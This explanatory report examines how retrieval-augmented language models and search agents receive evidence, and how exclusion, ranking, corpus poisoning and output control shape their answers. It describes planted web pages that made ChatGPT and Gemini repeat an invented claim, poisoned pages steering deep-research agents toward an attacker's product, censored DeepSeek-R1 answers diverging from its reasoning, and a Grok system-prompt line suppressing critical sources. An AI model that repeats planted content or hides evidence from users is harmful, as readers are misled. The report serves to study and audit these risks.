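# Controlling what evidence a retrieval-augmented model is allowed to see

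## How a retrieval-augmented model gets its evidence, and who can control it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that another program has fetched for it, as well as what it learned in training. Chatbots that search the web use RAG, and so do assistants that answer from a company's files. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They joined a text-generating model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, split into 21 million passages of up to 100 words.

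A model that works from training alone stores its knowledge in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can easily correct a single fact there or trace a statement to its source. A retrieval-augmented model draws on a separate collection of documents, so an engineer can replace an old copy with a newer one, and a reader can check the passages behind an answer. Retrieval also made the output more accurate. Human judges compared 452 pairs of machine-written quiz questions and found the version with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the version without retrieval more factual in 7.1%.

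Retrieval also makes a model's answers depend on outside documents. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 studies and concluded that an attacker can steer an answer by changing the documents or how the system selects them, without touching the model or the prompt that the user sees. People who would not call themselves attackers can also steer answers this way, such as the company that runs the system or a newspaper that blocks the company's crawlers.

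### One question through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Does Tarvelin damage the liver?" (Tarvelin is an invented drug.) Before the question arrived, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically) gathered pages, or a company uploaded its files. The system's corpus is all the documents it can retrieve from.

Software then splits each document into passages. OpenAI's document search service uses passages of 800 tokens by default, each sharing 400 tokens with its neighbour, according to the company's guide, *Retrieval* (a token is a word or part of one). The length is a compromise, because long passages obscure the central idea and short ones break up the meaning, as Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. If a caveat appears two pages after the finding it qualifies, it may well be in a different passage, and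 the system can then retrieve the finding without it.

Next, an embedding model turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. OpenAI illustrates this with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question, but its embedding is 65% similar to the question's. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares the most words with the question, but its embedding is 28% similar.

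When the question arrives, the retriever, the component that scores documents against a query and returns the best matches, makes an embedding of the question too. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, scored each passage with this formula:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here q is the question, p is a passage, and E_Q and E_P are the models that turn each into a list of numbers. The dot is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. With lists of two numbers instead of the real system's 768, a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a passage at (0.96, 0.28) score 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80. Drawn as arrows, both lists have length 1, so the score equals the cosine of the angle between them, a measure that many systems use. The passage's list does not depend on the question, so a system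 can compute millions of passage embeddings in advance.

Karpukhin and colleagues trained the two models to score a question and passage high when the passage answers the question, and low otherwise. On real Google queries, the 20 highest-scoring passages included the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. The training didn't take into account whether passages were true, so a false passage that reads like an answer can score as high as a true one.

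For the Tarvelin question, imagine a corpus with five relevant passages:

| Passage | Score |
|---|---|
| A. Hospital registry: 3% of patients on Tarvelin developed liver injury | 0.80 |
| B. Drug regulator: doctors should test patients' livers every month | 0.77 |
| C. Manufacturer's leaflet: liver tests in the trials matched placebo | 0.74 |
| D. Manufacturer's press release: patients tolerate Tarvelin well | 0.71 |
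| E. Pharmacy page: common side effects are headache and nausea | 0.69 |

The system gives the model only the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k. With k = 3, the model receives A, B and C. Passage D scores 0.03 too low to be included, and the user never learns that it existed.

Many systems add a reranker, a second, slower model that reorders the retriever's candidates before the system passes the top ones to the main model. OpenAI's file search tool for developers, for example, rewrites the user's question, splits complex questions into several searches, runs both keyword and embedding searches, reranks the results and, by default, passes at most 20 passages to the model. The passages the model receives for one question are its evidence set.

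A program then pastes the evidence set into a prompt with the question and instructions, and the model writes an answer, often with citations. The citations show only part of the evidence. According to OpenAI's guide *Web search*, developers can request a full list of the pages the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. Neither list includes passages that fell below the cut.

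The evidence set does not fully determine the answer, because the model can also draw on what it learned in training. When Lewis and colleagues tested the model on the Google queries, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer.

### Who can act at each step

There are three ways to change the evidence set. Exclusion keeps a document out, either because it never enters the corpus or because it is rejected by a source filter, a rule that admits or excludes documents by origin, date, permission or content. Ranking leaves the document in the corpus but moves it above or below the cutoff. Planting, which security researchers call corpus poisoning, adds documents intended to be retrieved and change the answer. When k is 3, the model sees neither a deleted passage nor one ranked fourth. Both are omissions, meaning relevant documents that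 exist but are missing from the evidence set.

Publishers can exert control when crawlers collect pages. A website can list the crawlers it wants to keep away in a file named robots.txt. According to OpenAI, a site that blocks its search crawler will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though it may still appear as a plain navigation link. OpenAI also says robots.txt may not apply when a user's request triggers the visit, so a publisher may not be able to block every visit this way.

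Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Some of those crawlers only collect training data and don't affect retrieval. The firm BuzzStream counted retrieval crawlers separately and found that 71% of 100 top news sites in the US and UK blocked at least one crawler that fetches pages for live answers, according to Search Engine Journal. A site that blocks one crawler may still be visible to some assistants, but a corpus built by crawlers that comply with these blocks will tend to lack reputable news more often than misinformation, without anyone having planned it.

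The operator (whoever runs the RAG system) controls the most steps. It chooses the documents, the passage length, the embedding model, the filters, k, the reranker and the wording of the prompt. Some of these choices take a single line in a request. For instance, OpenAI's web search tool lets developers allow up to 100 domains or block up to 100, and restrict the tool to stored copies of pages. Settings chosen to improve quality can also exclude evidence. A higher minimum score keeps out weak matches, but OpenAI warns that it may also exclude useful ones.

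An operator that buys web search from another company gives up part of this control. The search provider controls the index and the ranking, and the operator sees only the results, not what the provider left out. A state can usually act through the other parties, by ordering a publisher to take a page down, a search provider to delist it or an operator to filter it. In each case the model receives the same evidence, with that page missing.

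The remaining case is an outsider who can only publish web pages. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, posted an invented article on his own website praising technology reporters for their hot-dog eating, and described the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated the claim. He had chosen a subject that hardly anyone searches for, so his page had almost no competition, and planting a claim would be harder on a subject with many competing pages.

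Researchers know far more about outsiders than about insiders. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 dealt mainly with planted content and only 5 with tampering in queries, ranking or the retriever. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by capability, from people who publish their own pages to those who control search services and crawlers, and none of its 34 main studies covered the last group. This gap is partly due to how attacks are defined. An operator that applies its own block-list is not an attacker, so a security survey has little reason to count it, although it may affect the answer just as much.

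### Intake control and output control

Exclusion, ranking and planting are all forms of intake control because they change what the model reads. Under output control, the model has the evidence, but someone arranges for its answer to be refused, cut or rewritten. They can do this through training, an instruction in the prompt, or a second program that screens the finished text. The Tarvelin question shows the difference between intake and output control.

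| Kind of control | Evidence set | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | It can. A hospital registry found liver injury in 3% of patients and the regulator advises monthly tests, although the manufacturer's trials found no difference from placebo. |
| Exclusion: a block-list names the hospital and the regulator | C, D, E | Probably not. In trials, liver tests matched placebo. |
| Ranking: the operator takes 0.15 off the scores of A and B | C, D, E | Probably not. In trials, liver tests matched placebo. |
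| Planting: an outsider publishes three pages that repeat the question and deny any risk | The three planted pages | No. Several sources agree that it is safe. |
| Output control: refusal | A, B, C | The assistant cannot discuss this drug. |
| Output control: cutting | A, B, C | In trials, liver tests matched placebo. |
| Output control: rewriting | A, B, C | Tarvelin is safe for the liver. |

Under exclusion and ranking, the model's answer accurately reflects its evidence. Its citations are real and the leaflet does contain the trial result, so a program that compares the answer with the evidence set will find nothing wrong. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, similarly argue that when documents have been planted, methods that check an answer against its sources come too late to protect the sources.

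Output control, by contrast, can leave a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. For the 99 topics that the model censored most often, the researchers counted words from the prompt in the reasoning and in the answer. In nearly all cases the reasoning contained significantly more of them. Counting words is a crude measure, since any summary drops some, but the pattern was consistent, and the topics included the Hong Kong protests and criticism of Xi Jinping. An auditor who can read the reasoning can find this kind of suppression. But if passages A and B never reached the prompt, the reasoning contains no trace of them, and the auditor has to look for them outside the model.

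In one borderline case, an operator leaves passage A in the prompt but adds an instruction to ignore hospital data. This counts as output control because the model still receives the passage. A record of the full prompt would show the instruction.

### What search agents add

The systems described so far search once, using the user's question or a tidied version of it. A search agent runs the search itself. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the model breaks a complex request into parts, issues a query for each, examines the results, works out what is missing and searches again with new wording. According to Luo and colleagues, ordinary RAG runs one retrieval round per question, while "deep research" products, which write long reports with citations, run tens to hundreds. The corpus also changes from a curated collection to the open web.

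Each of the agent's choices is another point of control. The agent words the query, which determines which pages can match, and then picks which results to open. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide to search for its Claude models, newer models can also write and run code that filters the results before any of them enter the context window, the text that the model reads as it answers. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) adds the agent's own notes to these points of control, because several systems store interim findings and write the final report from them.

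These choices lose evidence even when nobody interferes. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested whether agents could find the papers that had inspired a piece of research. Of the relevant papers that the retriever ranked in its top 100, one agent kept 57% in its own top 20 and a deep research agent kept 48%. In one case, the retriever ranked two relevant papers first and fifth, and both agents retrieved them in their first search, but one agent kept only one of them and the other kept neither. Anyone who suspects a filter because a document is missing from an agent's report therefore first needs to rule out that the agent dropped it on its own.

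Each round of retrieval also affects the next. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a study of tampered-with retrievers, explains that the agent chooses its queries and decides when to stop based on what the retriever returns. One manipulated result can therefore change the later searches as well as the answer. Luo and colleagues showed that this kind of manipulation works without hidden commands. They planted pages that introduced a made-up criterion for comparing products, and the attacker's product became the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports.

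Repeated searching could also work as a safeguard, if an agent that receives bad pages looks for better ones. *DeepStress* (2026) found some sign of this when it lowered the quality of the documents agents received. Agents built on GPT models generally searched more, especially at high reasoning effort, while most specialised open-weight models (which anyone can download) hardly changed their behaviour. The extra searching depends on the pages looking poor. Passages C, D and E are relevant and come from identifiable sources, so an agent that receives only those three has little reason to search again.

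## Working out how much selected evidence is worth

Passages C, D and E are accurate, and none of them reports liver damage from Tarvelin. If the retriever picked them as the best matches from everything written about the drug, they are fair evidence that it is safe. If a block-list first removed the hospital registry and the regulator, the same passages are much weaker evidence. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. A reader can use probability theory to work out how much such evidence should change their belief.

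### Updating on the choice as well as the content

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief after an observation. For a claim H, it reads:

new odds of H = old odds of H × P(observation | H) / P(observation | not H)

P(observation | H) is the probability of making the observation if H is true. Odds of 3 mean 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, so an observation three times as likely when H is true as when it is false triples the odds.

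When a reader receives a supporting document, the observation that belongs in the formula is that somebody, following some rule, gave them that document. It is easy to enter the document alone by mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. The contestant must then decide whether to switch to door 3.

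If the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room, whether to switch depends on the host's rule for opening doors. If he always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, he is certain to open door 2 when the prize is behind door 3, but opens it only half the time when the prize is behind door 1. Door 3 is therefore twice as likely as door 1, and the contestant should switch. If he opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, the contestant should stay. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) covers a variant in which the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally knocks a door open, which also leaves the other two doors equally likely.

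### Three documents under three rules

Suppose ten independent documents bear on a hypothesis H. Each supports H with probability 0.7 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false. The reader starts with a probability of 0.5 for H, which is odds of 1, and then sees three of the documents, all supporting H.

**Random draw.** Someone drew three of the ten documents at random. Each supporting document multiplies the odds of H by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so three multiply them by 12.7. The probability of H rises to 12.7/13.7, or 0.93.

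Someone who cherry-picks shows three supporting documents whenever at least three exist, so the reader learns only that at least three of the ten support H. If H is false, the chances of zero, one and two supporting documents are 0.0282, 0.1211 and 0.2335, which leaves 0.6172 for three or more. If H is true, the chance of three or more is 0.9984. The likelihood ratio is 1.62, and the probability of H is 0.62.

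If someone shows the full list of supporting documents, the reader can work out that the other seven do not support H. Each of those seven multiplies the odds of H by 0.3/0.7. Three of them cancel the three supporting documents, and the remaining four leave odds of (0.3/0.7)⁴ = 0.034, so the probability of H falls to 0.03.

| Rule | Chance of this observation if H is true | If H is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H |
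|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.343 | 0.027 | 12.7 | 0.93 |
| Cherry-picking | 0.998 | 0.617 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| Full list | 0.009 | 0.267 | 0.034 | 0.03 |

The value of cherry-picked evidence also depends on the size of the pool. If only three documents exist, a cherry-picker can show three that support H only when all three do, so the probability of H is 0.93, the same as with a random draw. With 20 documents, it is 0.51. On a subject with thousands of web pages, a cherry-picker can almost always find three that support H, so those three are almost no evidence for it.

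A reader who doesn't know the rule can average over the candidate rules. If the three rules start out equally likely, the probability of H is 60%. Seeing three agreeing documents also raises the probability of cherry-picking from 33% to 71%, because cherry-picking produces them much more often than the other two rules do.

### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky's main example is a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer says only true things but leaves out whatever would hurt the sale. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds have more often than empty ones. A listener who took each statement at face value would end up believing whatever the arguer wanted, provided the arguer had enough signs to choose from.

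The cherry-picker's case is still evidence, even though he would have argued for any box whose owner paid him, because what he can find to say depends on the box. In the example with ten documents, his case raises the reader's probability of H from 0.50 to 0.62, which makes it weak evidence. A better case is stronger evidence. If his rule is to show seven supporting documents whenever seven exist, and he shows them, the probability of H is 0.98, because seven would exist only about 1% of the time if H were false.

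If the cherry-picker cannot produce three supporting documents, that failure is even more informative, and the probability of H drops to 0.004. He succeeds 81% of the time, and the small gains from success and rarer large losses from failure average out to a probability of exactly 0.50. No selection rule can raise, on average, the belief of a reader who knows the rule, so cherry-picking only works as persuasion on people who misjudge it.

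Yudkowsky also warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. People who already know the best arguments for their own side have no reason to suppose that the arguer is hiding more of them, so the unwelcome argument still counts. Someone hearing about a subject for the first time, from one side only, should be much more careful. By the same reasoning, a model that learned a lot about a drug in training can weigh a one-sided evidence set against what it already knows, but the evidence set may be all it has on a drug that came out last month.

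### When silence counts as bad news

Under the full-list rule, the seven documents the reader never saw mattered more than the three shown. Disclosure theory, a branch of economics, studies when readers can draw conclusions from evidence they weren't shown. It assumes that a sender knows the facts, wants the reader to believe something, and can hide evidence but not forge it. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) recounts, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both showed in 1981 that such a sender ends up revealing everything if he can prove any true claim.

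Suppose drug companies each have a report that scores their drug's safety from 1 to 5, with every score equally likely, and they want readers to expect a high score. If readers assumed that a silent company had an average score of 3, companies with a 4 or 5 would publish. The silent ones would then have scores of 1 to 3, so readers would lower their guess to 2, and companies with a 3 would publish as well. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so companies with a 2 publish too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with only the companies that scored 1 staying silent, so readers can infer their score.

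The argument works only if the reader knows that the sender has evidence. Suppose half of the companies never ran the study and cannot prove that they didn't. Their drugs score 3 on average, which raises readers' estimate for a silent company to about 2.6, so companies with a 1 or 2 do better by staying silent. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces this exception to Dye (1985) and to Jung and Kwon (1988). It also lists the cost of disclosure as an exception, since a company may stay silent just to save money.

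The reader must also know the sender's motive. A reader who can't tell whether the company wants a high score or a low one won't know which kind of report it is hiding. *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure* (Hu and Sobel, 2018) notes that a single sender is enough for full disclosure only under strong assumptions about preferences, and that additional senders generally help. Unravelling can also stop early if the reader has only a few possible actions, as *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains. If a patient will take any drug with a score of at least 3, a company can prove that its drug meets that threshold without revealing the exact score.

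### Why a model can rarely read silence this way

A model behind a retriever seldom meets these conditions. Its prompt usually includes nothing about the size of the corpus, the filters or the passages below the cutoff. The regulator's page on Tarvelin might be missing because a filter removed it, but also because the regulator never wrote one, a crawler obeyed robots.txt, the page ranked fourth, or a search agent dropped it. These innocent explanations make censorship harder to detect, just as the existence of untested drugs makes it harder to tell when a silent company has a bad report. The sender is often unclear too, since publishers, search providers and operators all influence the selection and want different things.

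How much a missing warning lowers the chance of harm depends on how reliably the system retrieves warnings. Suppose a drug has a 0.5 chance of harming the liver, and regulators publish warnings for 90% of harmful drugs and for no safe ones. If the system retrieves 95% of the warnings that exist, finding none lowers the chance of harm to 0.13. If it retrieves only 30%, finding none lowers the chance to 0.42. The reader sees no warning in either case and can't tell from the passages which system retrieved them.

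Some designers decide in advance how to treat a claim that the evidence doesn't mention. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedic claims written by a language model, instructs its fact-checking model never to treat a missing mention as a refutation. Without that instruction, a naive checker confuses "the evidence doesn't mention X" with "the evidence contradicts X" and marks too many claims as false. The rule is a sensible default when nobody knows how complete the evidence is, but it discards information when the source is a complete official register and the name in question isn't on it.

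### People who know the rule and still ignore it

An experiment on people suggests that knowing how evidence was selected may not be enough to work out what it is worth. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers, drawn by a computer from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding numbers from the other side if there were fewer than three. So after a guess of "above", every hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, and the best estimate for each was 70. Enke paid participants for accuracy and let them start only once they had correctly answered questions about the rule.

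In one round, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers hidden. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130, while counting each hidden number as 70 gives 110. Their mean answer was 119. A control group, who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, gave a mean answer of 110.

On a scale where 0 is the correct inference and 1 is ignoring the hidden numbers completely, the rule pushed answers up by 0.4 to 0.6. However, 60% of participants most often gave an answer of exactly 0 or exactly 1. Economists call the error of ignoring the hidden numbers selection neglect.

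Much of this neglect seems to come from not thinking about the hidden numbers at all. Neglect rose when Enke made the visible numbers more complicated, even though the hidden ones stayed just as easy to infer. Feedback on earlier rounds did not reduce it, but an on-screen reminder to consider the unseen numbers cut it by about half. An operator who publishes a filter's rule in a help page should therefore not expect most users to correct for the filter. A notice beside the answer saying that the system left out some sources might work better, though Enke did not test anything like that.

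### Tests on language models

Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, tested nearly the same thing on language models. They gave models the laboratory results of 500 patients in a coronary care unit and asked for each patient's risk of dying in hospital. Doctors order some tests only when they are worried, so a missing test often suggests a lower risk. Of the four prompts the researchers tried, one left out missing tests, one marked them "Not measured", one hinted that the gaps might mean something, and one explained what the gaps meant.

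The table gives the log-loss of four sizes of Qwen-3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Log-loss penalizes putting low probability on what actually happened, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.693.

| Prompt | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tests left out | 1.069 | 0.618 | 0.533 | 0.595 |
| Marked "Not measured" | 1.047 | 0.633 | 0.534 | 0.572 |
| Hint that gaps may matter | 0.878 | 0.609 | 0.568 | 0.644 |
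| Meaning of gaps explained | 0.836 | 0.507 | 0.426 | 0.489 |

Marking the gaps made little difference. The hint helped the smallest model but made the two largest worse, and larger models tended to raise their risk estimates after reading it, as if a missing test were a bad sign. Explaining the gaps gave the best score at every model size. But that prompt stated both the rule and the conclusion, so the result doesn't show that the models could have inferred the conclusion from the rule alone.

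The opposite mistake, reading too much into missing evidence, shows up in a test from *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026). One example asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and none of the titles in the prompt contains it. If the titles are the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If they are the top 20 results of a keyword search, or an index of the main track only, the answer is unknown. In each of 2,500 pairs of cases, the researchers kept the question and the facts the same and changed only how much the source covered.

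When the right answer was "unknown", Qwen3.5-9B answered "no" 37% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 41% and Gemma-4-12B 76%. Stating the rule in the prompt lowered these rates to 27%, 13% and 45%. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when in doubt lowered its rate further, to 13%, but it then failed to give a justified "no" in 31% of cases, up from 13%. All three models did worst when the prompt only implied that a source was partial, for example by naming the type of source. They recognised such cases at most 28% of the time under the four main prompts. This is a problem for RAG, because a top-k list is always partial but is rarely labelled as partial.

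Both studies used small models, well behind today's best, and neither gave a model both documents and the rule used to select them. Still, a model that doesn't account for how its evidence reached it will make both mistakes, missing some meaningful gaps and reading too much into others.

Detecting a gap is a separate difficulty. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are poor at detecting omitted text, but do much better when a placeholder marks the omission. A retriever leaves no placeholder, and the "Not measured" results suggest that even if it did, a model can detect a gap without interpreting it correctly.

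Telling a model who made a claim seems to have the same limit. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) studied 72 attacks in which a claim in an item's description steered a model's selection. Relabelling the claim as the publisher's own words stopped none of the attacks, and adding a warning stopped 21. Adding a note that the claim must not decide the selection stopped 69.

### When filtering does no harm

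Every retrieval system filters, since no model can read a whole corpus for each question. Kobayashi and colleagues call missing data informative when the pattern of gaps still provides information about the outcome after the reader has taken the visible data into account. An auditor can therefore consider a filter harmless if a reader who has the admitted documents would learn nothing more about the answer from knowing which ones the filter rejected.

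A filter that drops documents at random passes this test. The reader has less evidence but can take what remains at face value. A search that stops for reasons the reader can see also passes. Suppose someone reads documents in random order and stops at the third one that supports H, having also read one that doesn't. The probability of H is 0.84, the same as if they had stopped for a reason unrelated to the documents. Kevin He (2018), in *Mislearning from Censored Data*, studied managers who stop interviewing once they find a good enough candidate, and showed that people who reason correctly about chance still learn the truth from such shortened records. A search agent that stops early does no harm in this sense, as long as it also keeps the pages that disagree, because discarding them would make its record cherry-picked.

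Filtering out irrelevant passages helps, because in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) they generally lowered language models' confidence when they should have had no effect. Filters based on source are harder to judge. An allow-list of medical journals may be harmless if journals report liver damage from a drug about as readily as the excluded sources do. An allow-list of manufacturers' websites is not harmless, because those sites would probably be reassuring whether or not the drug was safe.

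Selectors with opposing motives can also make up for each other's omissions. Yudkowsky gives the example of a court, where one side or the other has a motive to present any given piece of evidence. He says that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when the question has only two sides. The web offers something similar when manufacturers, regulators and hospitals all publish on the same drug. But this protection depends on nobody filtering what they publish before it reaches the reader, because a single filter at the operator's end can remove one side completely.

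### How hard the full calculation is

The example with ten documents was easy because it allowed only three rules. Abram Demski shows how much harder the problem becomes without such a limit. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, he considers a listener who hears one statement after another from a speaker who may select but never lies. He argues that no listener can have all four of these properties:

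- The listener gives some probability to every list of statements that a computer program could produce.
- The listener trusts the speaker, so anything the speaker asserts becomes certain.
- The listener never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1.
- A computer could calculate the listener's beliefs.

In his proof sketch, one speaker the listener must consider is a program that recites every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. After enough theorems, the listener can become more than 50% confident that this is the speaker. This program will eventually recite every theorem, and the listener trusts the speaker, so the listener must already give each theorem more than 50% probability, including those not yet recited. By the third property, the negation of each theorem gets less than 50%. A program that could calculate the listener's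 beliefs could therefore tell every theorem from every statement that the axioms refute, which logicians have proved no program can do.

The difficulty is that the listener cannot work out everything that follows from the speaker's rule, even though the speaker is not devious. The speaker follows a simple program, and the listener can predict what it will say next.

This result concerns what is possible in principle, and an auditor can avoid this limit by giving up the first property. Someone checking a RAG system can list a few plausible rules, such as no filter, a block-list of regulators or a boost for the operator's partners, and compare how well each predicts the evidence set. But if the real rule isn't on the list, the calculation can give a wrong answer with high confidence. An operator who discloses the actual rule, the size of the corpus and the number of rejected documents removes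 most of that risk, provided the disclosure is true.

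## Examining the filters that decide which sources are admitted

Whether a filter weakens the evidence depends on its rule, so anyone judging a system must first find out which rules it applies. Developers can list websites to admit or exclude. Access rights, date limits and publishers' choices keep out more documents, and a company can add an instruction about sources to the prompt. Software also loses text by accident when it converts files.

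### Domain lists in the major search tools

A domain is a website's name, such as example.org. An allow-list limits a search to the domains it names, while a block-list allows every domain except those it names. Both lists need maintenance, because an outdated allow-list will shut out a drug regulator that has moved to a new domain, and an outdated block-list will let in every junk site that has appeared since it was written.

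According to their current documentation, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all let developers filter web searches by domain, with different limits:

| Search tool | Allow-list | Block-list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, web search | Up to 100 domains | Up to 100 domains |
| Anthropic, web search | Yes, but not together with a block-list | Yes, but not together with an allow-list |
| Google, search for Gemini models | No such setting | Up to 2,000 domains by default |
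| Google, search tool for agents | Up to 20 domains | Up to 2,000 domains |
| xAI, web search | Up to 5 domains | Up to 5 domains |

A hundred domains are a tiny part of the web, but they can include every authoritative site on a narrow subject. In the Tarvelin example, blocking two domains removed both warnings. Whoever chooses the domains for a five-entry allow-list largely determines the answer.

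Some filters don't give developers a list of the sites they admit or block. Google lets developers block sites that it suspects of phishing (imitating a real site to steal passwords). The developer chooses how confident Google must be, and Google decides which sites meet that level. Google's *Web Grounding for Enterprise* describes a search service for finance, healthcare and the public sector that covers only part of what Google Search does. Google recommends its ordinary search to customers who don't need the service's compliance controls, because ordinary search reaches more of the web.

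The matching rules can surprise developers. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for example.com also covers docs.example.com, but not the reverse. The search tool accepts an entry for one part of a site, such as example.com/blog. The fetch tool, which downloads a page from its address, compares only domains and never matches such an entry. A developer who blocks example.com/blog therefore keeps the blog out of search results but does not stop the model from fetching a post. An organisation's administrator can also set a list, so a developer's requests may be filtered even if the developer sets no filter. A 2025 version of Anthropic's guide explains that a single request can narrow this list but not widen it.

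A filter may also fail to work as intended. In a forum thread, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that OpenAI's search tool had listed blocked domains among its sources in 13 of 213 tests. Someone who replied could not reproduce the fault, and the developer did not see it again in two or three later runs. This is weak evidence of a fault, but developers can easily check for one by comparing the list of consulted pages with the block-list. This check will not reveal pages that the filter removed by mistake, since they do not appear among the consulted pages.

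The records from Anthropic's search tool also have gaps. When a search matches nothing, the tool returns an empty list and no error. If an allow-list excludes every relevant page, the model presumably gets the same result as it would for a subject nobody has written about. Anthropic also encrypts the text of search results. A developer sees each page's address, title and age, plus up to 150 characters of any cited passage, and has to download the page separately to read the rest, by which time it may have changed.

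### Permissions, dates and crawler blocks

Many companies want an assistant that searches internal files but shows each employee only what that person may open. Suppose a search about Tarvelin would rank passages A, B, C, D and E in that order, and A and B come from restricted files. If the system applies permissions before it ranks, an employee without access to those files gets the top three permitted passages, C, D and E. If it ranks first and applies permissions only to the top three, the employee gets C but misses D and E, which they are allowed to see.

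When a filter admits only files the user may open, two colleagues with different access can get different answers to the same question without knowing why. Telling them why can reveal what the filter is meant to hide. If someone searches for job cuts in their own office, a note that the system withheld four documents gives away the secret. A general notice that the answer draws only on files the user may open avoids this problem, but the user still can't tell whether anything relevant is missing.

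Date limits matter most in tests of forecasting. Researchers often test a model on past questions because they already know the outcomes, so they have to hide every document that reveals them. Suppose the question is whether a regulator will restrict Tarvelin before July 2026, and the model may use only what people could read on 1 January 2026. Neither publication date nor update date works for filtering a 2025 news page that its editors updated in August 2026. If the filter uses the date of first publication, it admits the page and leaks the answer. If it uses the date of the last update, which Anthropic's search results give, it rejects the whole page, including the 2025 text that the model should have had.

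An archived copy from December 2025 solves both problems. A search tool's stored pages may not. OpenAI's "cached" mode for agents, for example, avoids the live internet but isn't guaranteed to return copies from a chosen day. Ranking can also leak information if the search engine has learned from later clicks which pages turned out to matter. Unlike most faulty filters, which make a system's evidence worse, a leaky date limit makes it too good, so the model looks like a better forecaster than it is.

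Publishers also filter sources by blocking crawlers, and the system's operator may not know which pages were kept out. These blocks don't depend on what a page says, but they can still skew the evidence. Suppose a corpus has 90 reputable sites and 10 misinformation sites, and 60% of the reputable sites and 9% of the misinformation sites block the system's crawler. Those are the shares that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found for blocking at least one AI crawler. Then 36 reputable sites and about 9 misinformation sites would remain, and misinformation would grow from 10% of the sites to 20%. The real effect is probably smaller, since a site that blocks one crawler may admit another.

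### Instructions about sources in Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation with its chatbot. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI had released Grok 3 the week before, and Musk was promoting Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking AI".

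The users could find the line because xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that several people pointed it out on X. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed it there and said that an employee who thought the change would help had made it without asking anyone at the company. He added in another post that this person used to work at OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

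According to Babuschkin, xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and Musk was never involved. He argued that the system had worked as it should because the open prompts had exposed the problem. xAI did not immediately answer Nolan's request for comment, so the explanation depends on Babuschkin's posts. The line's existence is better supported, because users had read it and xAI had confirmed it.

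This rule is worse than most filters because it selects documents by their conclusions. It excludes articles that accuse Musk of spreading misinformation and admits articles that clear him. If Grok followed the rule strictly, the remaining sources would clear him whether or not the accusation was true, so they would be almost no help in judging it.

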